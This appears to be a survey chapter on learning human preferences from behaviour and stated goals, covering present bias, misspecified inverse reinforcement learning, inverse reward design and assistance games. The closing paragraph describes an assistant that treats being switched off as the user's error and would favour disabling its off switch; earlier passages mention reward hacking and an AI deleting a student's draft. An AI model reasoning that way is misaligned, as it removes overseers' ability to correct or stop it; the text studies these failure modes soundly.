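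Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose the late-night viewer gets a reward of 6 from watching now and 10 tomorrow from a good night's sleep, and multiplies future rewards by 0.5. At eleven o'clock, watching is worth 6 and sleep is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the viewer leans towards watching. The day before, both rewards are in the future, so watching is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 and sleep is worth 5. The viewer would then install an app that blocks videos after eleven.

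An ordinary discount factor doesn't produce this reversal. If each day of delay halved a reward, then on the day before, watching would be worth 3 and sleep 2.5, so watching would still rank higher, as it does at eleven.

With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the one-unit advantage of watching at eleven makes this viewer watch on 73% of nights without a blocker, matching the record. The day before, a viewer who expects to give in compares 5 with 3 and so installs the blocker about 88% of the time. The plain noisy-choice model can't explain both figures. Fitted to the evenings, it puts watching 1 unit ahead of sleep, but fitted to the blocker choices, it puts sleep 2 units ahead. An observer who trusts the evenings therefore has to treat the blocker installations as repeated mistakes.

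A present-bias model fits both. Let W be the reward for watching, S the reward for sleep and d the multiplier for the future. The evenings give dS − W = −1 and the blocker gives d(S − W) = 2. If d is 0.5, the solution is W = 6 and S = 10. If d is 0.8, it is W = 15 and S = 17.5. Sleep has the higher reward for any d between 0 and 1, so the designer needs to know the type of bias, but not its strength, to rank the two correctly.

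The order still depends on a normative assumption, namely that d is an error and not part of what the viewer wants.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

A person who doesn't expect to give in to temptation has no reason to install a blocker. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) therefore modelled two kinds of present-biased agent. A naive agent assumes its later self will share its current priorities, while a sophisticated one predicts its own lapses. Both divide a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias.

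The agents walk around a small map in search of lunch. The naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the store. This detour is the same kind of evidence as the blocker, since it makes sense only for someone who wants the cafe and expects to be tempted.

The observer starts with a range of possible tastes, beliefs about which places are open, values of k, noise levels and agent types. For each combination, it calculates how probable the observed walk would be, then updates by Bayes' rule. Several explanations often remain plausible. For example, if a closed noodle shop is also on the longer route, the agent may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

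In one test, the agent went to the donut store twice and took the detour to the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without present bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% said the agent preferred the cafe. They count this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

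Background knowledge changed people's explanations. The 120 people who knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the cafe before rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. People without this background favored false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Human judgment is therefore an awkward standard for such a model, because it also depends on prior assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority.

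### Learning the bias from data

An AI system that assumes the wrong bias can act against a person's wishes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. An AI system that assumed present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

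Some researchers tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. Because behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the observer knows the rewards in some tasks or the person is close to optimal. They trained a neural network to turn a map and its rewards into a policy like the demonstrator's. They then adjusted the rewards on new maps until the network's output matched the demonstrator's behaviour there.

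The twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal agent, five agents with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. The maps were 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares, and every method had 8,000 demonstrations. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned with the rewards it inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. Learning the planner from known rewards earned 90% on average, and learning it by assuming the demonstrators were near-optimal earned 86%. With the same network, assuming Boltzmann-rational demonstrators earned 80% and assuming optimal ones earned 67%.

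This gain is small compared with the reward lost by using a learned network instead of an exact planner. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98% and the learned ones about 87%. The exact planner also earned 96 to 99% for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it did not model their biases. It did much worse with noise, earning only 9% for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Learning the bias therefore helped little when demonstrators erred consistently, but an exact planner with the wrong assumption about noise could not replace learning when their choices were noisy.

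Without the assumption of near-optimality, the network's inferred rewards earned only about 3%. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that assumed near-optimality. This illustrates Christiano's worry, because a designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one whose rewards earned almost nothing.

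### Wrong models and useful mistakes

Researchers usually test bias models on simulated people, partly because they can only check an inferred reward if they know the true one, and with real people they would have to infer that too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short planning horizons and an illusion of control over chance events. They produced each by changing one part of the standard calculation an optimal agent uses to value its actions.

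They ran these agents in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and measured how much probability an observer finally gave to the true one. An observer who treated a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the starting probabilities. For example, someone who plans only a few steps ahead might walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further off. The Boltzmann model implies that they compared the two, so the observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

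Assuming the right type of bias often helped even when its assumed strength was wrong. An observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. This is encouraging because designers are more likely to know that people are short-sighted than exactly how short-sighted they are.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the observer has the right model. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. The observer typically assigned about 25% probability to the true reward function, no better than chance. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. Because of that difference, the observer typically assigned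 about 50% probability to the true reward function.

Seven of the eight irrationalities, including Boltzmann noise, were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. But to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, the observer needs a precise model of the bias, and nobody has one for real people.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model can lead to a badly wrong reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that it can when actions vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of observations, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by as little as one likes in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

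The construction relies on narrow spikes in the probability of stopping at a particular time. Suppose the viewer can switch off at any instant and is recorded doing so at 11:42 and seven seconds. The observer's model spreads the probability smoothly over the evening. This matches the real viewer's behavior, except that if they value sleep above everything, they are many times more likely to stop at almost exactly that instant than the model implies. The spike is so narrow that the chance of stopping within it is still tiny and the distribution barely changes, but the one observation falls inside it. An observer who doesn't know about the spike therefore misses the strongest evidence in the record that the viewer values sleep above everything.

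Real people are unlikely to have spikes exactly where someone happens to observe them. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that excludes such cases, and found one in strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter changes, the logarithm of an action's probability must follow a curve with a single peak and at least a minimum curvature, c. If raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. When both the real person and the model meet this condition,

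expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error,

where the model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the person's real and modelled choices. Better models then guarantee a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

The condition can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a nine-square map on which going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

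They also tested the relationship with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the flights. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-perfect pilot to form the observer's model of the players. The error in the inferred position fell as the imitation program's share of the mixture rose. However, the reward had only one unknown number, and the model improved because the researchers mixed in an accurate model of the players, which a designer wouldn't have.

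### What each standard model can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong. They counted the inferred reward as correct under a weaker standard if it had the same best policies as the true reward, and under a stronger one if it put all policies in the same order. They examined three models of behaviour: optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice, and maximal causal entropy, in which a person trades some reward for keeping their choices random.

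| Assumed model | Departures that still give the right best policies | Departures that still give the right order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None; the order can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any pattern of noise in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A different β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A different weight on randomness |

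An error in β is the clearest harmless case, because it rescales every inferred difference between options but doesn't change their order. The present-biased viewer is a harmful case for the Boltzmann model, which assumes that the best action is the most likely one. On most nights, this viewer takes the option with the lower reward.

A wrong discount factor is harmful under all three models. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct result. In 2023 they had presumed that it would. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one, on a scale where 0 means the two rewards rank policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order and 0.5 means roughly no relation. The same holds for any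 error about what actions lead to.

This happens because of potential shaping. Suppose the viewer's discount factor is 0.9, which gives watching a return of −0.8, but the observer assumes it is 0.89. Rewards of −890.8 for watching and 1,000 for the tired morning fit the observer's assumption, because −890.8 + 0.89 × 1,000 = −0.8. At the true discount factor, the same rewards give −890.8 + 900 = 9.2, so an assistant that used them would encourage the viewer to watch.

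A designer could exclude those rewards as implausible. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. Their results describe the worst case, in which a single bad example is enough for a model to fail.

Hong and colleagues, however, proved that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity and a unique best-fitting reward function, which rules out potential shaping. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the data best. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward values. If watching scores 0.01 more than sleep under one reward function and 0.01 less under another, the values almost agree but the best policies are opposite.

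The more optimistic result seems a reasonable guide when a designer knows almost everything about the reward and only has to infer a detail such as the position of a landing pad. The pessimistic result is more relevant to an assistant that has to learn what someone wants from their evenings, because many reward functions are plausible and published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

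### People who are still learning

All these models treat the person's way of choosing as fixed, but someone new to a film service may not yet know which films they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much they enjoyed the films.

An observer may know only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, meaning they eventually do about as well as if they had always chosen the best option. The observer can then guess that the person's latest choice is the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who does this loses hardly more in total than the person loses while learning.

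The rest of the reward function cannot be reliably inferred. For any method of inference, there is a learner of this kind for whom the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks to zero. A viewer who tries several genres and settles on thrillers has shown that they like thrillers best. Their viewing history may not show whether they liked comedies almost as much or couldn't stand them, so it is a poor guide to what to recommend when the thrillers run out.

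A stronger result follows from the stronger assumption that the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to their current estimates, and that these estimates approach the true rewards fast enough. The observer can then count how often the person has chosen each option and find the rewards that would produce those proportions. Early mistakes matter less as the record grows, and the average error goes to zero. The observer must know β and fix the sum of the rewards, since adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change the choice probabilities. The assumption excludes anyone whose experience permanently misleads them.

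### Biases that watching cannot reveal

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user of this kind, who repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed probability of success. The user holds a range of beliefs about each option's probability, draws a random guess from each range and picks the option with the highest guess. This rule, called Thompson sampling, normally leads to the best option. The biased user follows the rule correctly but misperceives the results.

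One bias is a fixed distortion in how the user perceives outcomes. Suppose the user perceives 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes. An option that succeeds half the time then seems to succeed 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. An accurate user with an option that really succeeds 60% of the time would behave exactly the same way, so an observer who sees only actions and doesn't know the true success rates can't tell the two users apart, however long the record. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, every classifier that Biechy and colleagues tried was right about half the time.

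This doesn't always make the inferred preferences wrong. As long as the user is more likely to perceive a success when an option succeeds than when it fails, the distortion keeps the options in their true order, and the user still tends towards the best one. The observer will misjudge how good the options are, but may still recommend the right one.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is more harmful. Biechy and colleagues model a user with this bias as someone who notices every success but overlooks more of an option's failures the more they trust it. Such a user can keep choosing an inferior option forever. In one simulation with four options, the biased user lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one over 1,000 rounds.

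An observer can expose this bias by making an option fail every time the user picks it. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In one simulation, after 16 forced failures in a row, the user's next choice identified their type about 95% of the time, assuming both types were equally common. A gentler version let the user choose freely and interfered only when they picked the option under test. It took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user faced about 10 forced failures instead of 16.

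The test assumes that the user follows Thompson sampling and has either this particular bias or none. A real person might stay with a failing option out of habit, or because they rightly believe that the failures are a temporary fault. Forcing failures can also fail to expose a fixed distortion. A user who misses some successes but sees every failure correctly reacts to the failures just as an accurate user would. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

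Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would be too many for most real services, because users would get frustrated, lose trust or leave. The failures would affect unbiased users too, and identifying a bias doesn't correct it. The researchers also say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, which rules out the simplest form of their own test. They would allow only low-stakes tests in which participants have consented and can check the evidence. For instance, the viewer might agree to rate their tiredness every morning for a month and then compare the ratings with a log of their late nights.

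## Can a stated goal serve as evidence instead of as the reward?

Designers can write down a reward function instead of inferring one from behaviour. A written reward function is about as explicit as a stated preference gets, but designers write it with particular situations in mind, so it is usually a proxy reward, meaning one they would not endorse in every situation. Suppose the late-night viewer, thinking of videos, tells an assistant to keep screen time after eleven as low as possible. If a friend in trouble makes a video call at half past eleven, an assistant that maximises the stated goal will cut it off.

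*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written goal as evidence about what its author wants. The viewer's instruction is good evidence about what they want for videos, because they were thinking of videos when they gave it, but very weak evidence about what they want for calls.

### How inverse reward design works

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce behaviour they truly value in the environment they had in mind, called the training environment. As with the taxi routes, a list of features φ describes each behaviour, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features. Let w̃ be the weights in the proxy and w* the weights the designer would really endorse. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. Then

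P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

This is Boltzmann-rational choice again, with the designer choosing among proxies, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing them. Bayes' rule turns it into a probability for each candidate set of true weights w:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to w before seeing the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the features of the behaviour that proxy would have produced.

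Suppose a robot earns 10 for fetching gold and loses 1 for each square of dirt it crosses. On the training map, it can cross six squares of dirt or take a shortcut over four squares of grass. The designer could write a proxy that sends it along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and writes the first. If the true penalty for grass is 2 a square, the dirt route is worth 4 and the shortcut 2. If the penalty is 1, the shortcut is worth 6. The dirt route is worth 4 in both cases, so exp(β w·φ̃) is the same and the difference in likelihood comes from Z(w). With β at 1, a designer who dislikes grass would write the dirt proxy 88% of the time, and one who minds grass no more than dirt would write it only 12% of the time. The robot can conclude that the designer probably dislikes grass.

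The reward function that is 0 everywhere does badly on this test, although it is consistent with anything a perfect chooser does. A designer with no preference between outcomes would be equally likely to write either proxy, so the zero reward gives the proxy they actually wrote a probability of only 50%. The method can reject the zero reward only because it makes the normative assumption that designers are reasonably good at writing goals.

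In realistic problems Z(w) is very hard to compute. There may be infinitely many proxies, and finding out how the robot would behave under each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One adds up the terms for a random sample of proxies. The other computes how the robot would behave under the actual proxy in training, treats this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and applies the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi drivers.

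### Lava

The robot now works on a map that contains lava. The direct route to the gold crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses nine squares of dirt. The designer never thought about lava, so the proxy gives it a weight of 0. Under the proxy, the direct route is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the detour 10 − 9 = 1, so a robot that maximises the proxy drives into the lava.

Suppose a robot that uses inverse reward design initially assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth 2, 0 or −10. The training map had no lava, so the robot would have crossed zero lava squares there under any proxy. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in every term of the formula, and the three values remain equally likely after the robot receives the proxy.

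Even if the robot knows it is uncertain about lava's value, it will still cross the lava if it maximizes average reward. The three possible values average about −2.7, so the direct route is worth about 1.7 on average, more than the detour's 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The direct route could be worth as little as 7 − 20 = −13, while the detour is worth 1 regardless of lava's value, so the robot takes the detour.

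One problem with this rule is that its choice depends on where zero is set. Adding a constant to every route's reward normally doesn't change which route is best, but here the constant can differ between candidate rewards. Suppose the robot scores each route by how much better it is than the direct one. The direct route then always scores 0. If lava is worth 2, the direct route is worth 11 and the detour scores −10, so worst-case planning sends the robot into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results by measuring rewards against the robot's average behaviour in training. That behaviour never touched lava, so the robot still treats lava as risky and familiar terrain as safe.

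Inverse reward design was tested on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava and did much better than following the proxy reward literally. It also helped with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its reward function in a way the designer didn't intend. In that test, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every square in training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot went to the lava when its proxy relied on the second sensor. The training maps gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both agreed.

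A harder version had no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the researchers fitted the proxy directly to the measurements. Both robots did worse when the researchers first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and based the proxy on those labels. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference was harder because a proxy based on labels is not a weighted sum of the measurements. It had to find weights that matched the behaviour as well as estimate its uncertainty about them.

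The researchers chose the proxies in all of these tests, and no human designer took part. The model also treats designers' errors as independent, but someone who forgets about calls when writing one instruction will probably forget about them in the next.

### Asking the designer to choose between goals

A robot that is unsure about a goal could ask about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants a cheap flight but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells her assistant to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wanted. She stops there, having forgotten about overnight flights. Her final reward function shows that the $7 flight was the best one available, but it doesn't show how she would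 rank the others.

The active method asks her to choose between two reward functions. Both ignore layovers, but one would pick the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she chooses the second function, and the assistant learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

Questions about second-best options can reveal a lot. Someone who picks the best of five reward functions can give only five different answers, but someone who compares them in pairs can reveal a complete ranking, and there are 120 of those. To choose a question, the computer maximises

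H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. The second removes questions that would be hard to predict even for someone who knew what Alice wanted. If she is indifferent between two flights, for example, her answer is a coin toss and teaches the assistant very little.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a navigation task. After as few as five questions, offering small sets of options, even randomly chosen ones, led to better results in new environments than the original method, and well-chosen questions did better still. Answers about simple weighted sums were also enough to infer a more complex reward function in which features interacted.

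The simulated designers answered using the same formula, with the same β, that the computer used to interpret their answers, which is the most favourable case possible.

Asking more questions on the same map doesn't solve the lava problem either. Two reward functions that differ only about lava produce identical behaviour on a map without any, so the designer can't tell them apart there. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their method first picks environments that would reveal different things about the reward, then picks feedback within each that takes little effort to give. In their experiments, this led to smaller losses in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly. But someone still has to include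 a map with lava among the environments to choose from.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Writing a reward function, showing a robot what to do and pushing its arm aside look like very different acts. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a robot can interpret them all in the same way. In each case the person picks an option c from a set C, and a grounding function ψ maps every option to robot behaviour, or to a probability distribution over behaviours. The probability of the choice is

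P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ξ)]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ξ′)]),

where ξ is behaviour drawn from ψ(c), and the sum runs over every option c′ in C, with ξ′ drawn from ψ(c′).

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour they could have shown | That behaviour |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
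| Written reward | Every proxy they could have written | The robot's behaviour under that proxy in training |

Switching a robot off is also evidence about the reward. The person could have let the robot carry on but preferred it to stop where it was, so whatever it was about to do probably had a low reward.

Instructions in ordinary language, including those people type to language models, can be treated as proxies in the same way. Suppose the viewer says "no videos after eleven". An assistant could comply by blocking only videos or by locking the phone, which would also block calls. If the viewer wants calls to get through, blocking only videos is worth 2 and locking the phone is worth 0. If the viewer wants no phone use at all, the values are reversed. For an assistant that takes the words literally and is equally likely to comply in either way, the instruction has an average value of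 1 in both cases, so it provides no evidence about whether the viewer wants calls to get through.

But the viewer could have said "lock my phone". That instruction would be worth 0 to someone who wants calls and 2 to someone who doesn't. With β at 1, someone who wants calls would say "no videos" 73% of the time, compared with 27% for someone who doesn't. If the assistant started out undecided, hearing "no videos" should make it 73% confident that the viewer wants calls. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and people do it constantly. Jeon and colleagues give the example "do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

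A common formula also lets a robot combine evidence by multiplying the probabilities of everything the person did. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Larian and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions with only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons ruled out the most with unlimited feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ran a larger test in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), training systems on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments. Scores for groups of similar situations generally worked best, although demonstrations won in a swimming task. In some environments, systems trained on any of the six kinds did much worse than systems trained on the true reward.

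Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each piece of feedback is independent once the reward is known. If the viewer demonstrates, corrects and gives instructions while holding the same false belief about how tired late nights make them, the robot will treat one mistake as three independent pieces of evidence.

### When the assumed options are wrong

The formula needs the set of options the person chose from, but for most kinds of feedback nobody observes that set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

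The same thing can happen if the viewer's phone has a mode that blocks everything except calls, but the viewer has never heard of it. They want calls, so this mode would be worth 3 to them, a full lock 2 and no lock 0. They choose the full lock. If the assistant knows they were choosing between a full lock and no lock, it learns almost nothing about whether they want calls, because someone who didn't want calls would be only 1.08 times as likely to make this choice. If it wrongly assumes they considered the calls-only mode and rejected it, the ratio rises to 2.7, and it takes the choice as evidence that they don't want calls.

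Freedman and colleagues used simulated maps with lava to generate pairs of option sets, one that the person had and one that the robot assumed. They then calculated how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tried, but the averages differed. When the robot assumed all of the person's real options plus some extra ones, including one better than any the person had, the average loss was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6. When the robot also overlooked some of the real options, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7.

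The very large losses occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. For example, a person may be able to demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava, and pick the slightly better one. If the robot's model of their options leaves out the other bad route and includes shorter, safer ones, the robot infers that the person likes long routes and lava.

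Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. If the assumed set includes every option the person had, and they had a real choice, it also includes something worse than what they chose. The robot can still be wrong, as it is about the peanuts, but it is less likely to infer the exact opposite of the truth. The researchers generated most of the option sets at random, so the results don't show how often each error would occur with real people. In their one test with a realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot's inference was poor.

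### Goals that stay open

Inverse reward design treats a goal as evidence, but once it has drawn its conclusions the robot just acts on them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that any objective fixed in advance becomes dangerous if the system pursuing it is capable enough. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that lies somewhere between what maximising an arbitrary objective would achieve and what a system could achieve with no information at all. To avoid catastrophe, the written objective must contain at least

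D / p

bits of information about the true one. Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, taken for the most attainable outcome. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the designer has to identify acceptable outcomes and also list enough alternatives for when the first ones turn out to be impossible.

For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula can also give a much smaller figure. For example, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, if p is one in a million, the required average reward is 0.5, and maximising an arbitrary objective would yield about 0.01. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other or, in a second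 version, about outcomes outside its own group. People's preferences are much more regular than that. Still, the result gives a reason to keep updating the objective while the system acts, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy but don't analyse.

Assistance games are built around this idea. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. At each step the person takes an action h_t, the machine takes an action a_t, and both receive the reward R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ), where θ stands for whatever the person wants. Both try to maximise

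E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ)].

The person's policy can depend on θ, but the machine's can depend only on what it has seen. The machine therefore has to treat everything the person does as evidence about θ.

In this game, a machine asks a question because the answer will help it get more reward. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the viewer wants the phone locked tonight. Locking is worth 2 if so and −3 if not, so on average it is worth 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Asking first annoys the viewer, which subtracts 0.2, but if the viewer answers truthfully, the assistant can lock the phone only when the viewer wants it. Asking is then worth 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 on average, so the assistant asks. It gains nothing by talking the viewer into a particular answer, because its reward depends on θ and not on what the viewer says.

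The person also has a reason to teach. The 2016 version assumed that people act rationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed that assumption and made the game much faster to solve. In its solutions, the person acts partly to show the robot what they want, and the robot does better because it interprets their actions as teaching.

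### A test with real people

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person has to build a particular house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point.

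A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and its best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to simulate different moves before choosing one. It built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's work from 200 actions to 158.

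The quality of the assistant depended heavily on the model of the person used to train it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried models that simply pursue the reward, including one close to Boltzmann-rational choice. These models finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and they predicted people's next actions poorly. They also produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded playing.

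Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated the helpers on a five-point helpfulness scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, an expert human player 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. They also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When it built the walls too high and the person removed a block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

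Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same approach might work for chatbots. Messages would be the actions, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask about unclear requests and less reason to make bad work look good. They have not tested this. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's comparisons of its outputs, the usual way to train chatbots.

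### A person who does not know the reward

The participants in the Minecraft study could see a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but in most of life people have no such blueprint. If an assistant assumes that the viewer knows exactly what they want, it may stop asking too soon. Suppose it starts out undecided about whether the viewer wants no screen use at all after eleven, and assumes that their answers are right 90% of the time. The viewer says yes when asked, and yes again when asked if they are sure. If the assistant treats the two answers as independent evidence, it becomes almost 99% confident, even though the viewer still hasn't thought about calls.

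An assistant could instead assume that the viewer has clear preferences only about familiar situations, and that "no screens" is a simplification. It would then ask about cases where the simplification might fail, such as a friend who calls at midnight or a film the viewer has waited all year to see. Inverse reward design already does part of this, because it treats a goal as reliable only in the environment its author had in mind. But the assistant would need to know which situations the viewer had in mind, and people don't list them when they make a casual remark. Even with such a list, the viewer may be making up their mind as they answer, in which case the model is wrong to assume that θ existed before the assistant asked.

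### Too cautious, or cautious about the wrong things

Worst-case planning can stop a machine from doing anything useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. If it measures every reward against staying where it is, it will tend to stay there when it is very uncertain. A single candidate reward under which dirt is terrible is enough to keep it off every dirt path, however unlikely that candidate is. A designer could reduce the influence of a single improbable candidate by having the robot plan for the average of the worst tenth instead. The robot could also ask people questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be essential, but in an unfamiliar place it might have to ask about almost everything.

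Uncertainty helps only if the true reward is among the possibilities the machine considers. Suppose an assistant is sure that locking the phone at eleven is worth either 1 or 2 more than leaving it alone. Tonight the viewer is on the phone to a friend, so locking it is really worth −3, and the viewer switches the assistant off. With β at 1, the assistant gave this a 27% probability if locking is worth 1 and 12% if it is worth 2. Its estimate therefore moves towards 1, but can never fall below 1, however many times the viewer switches the assistant off. The assistant will treat each switch-off as the viewer's mistake, and it would expect the viewer to be better off if it disabled the switch.

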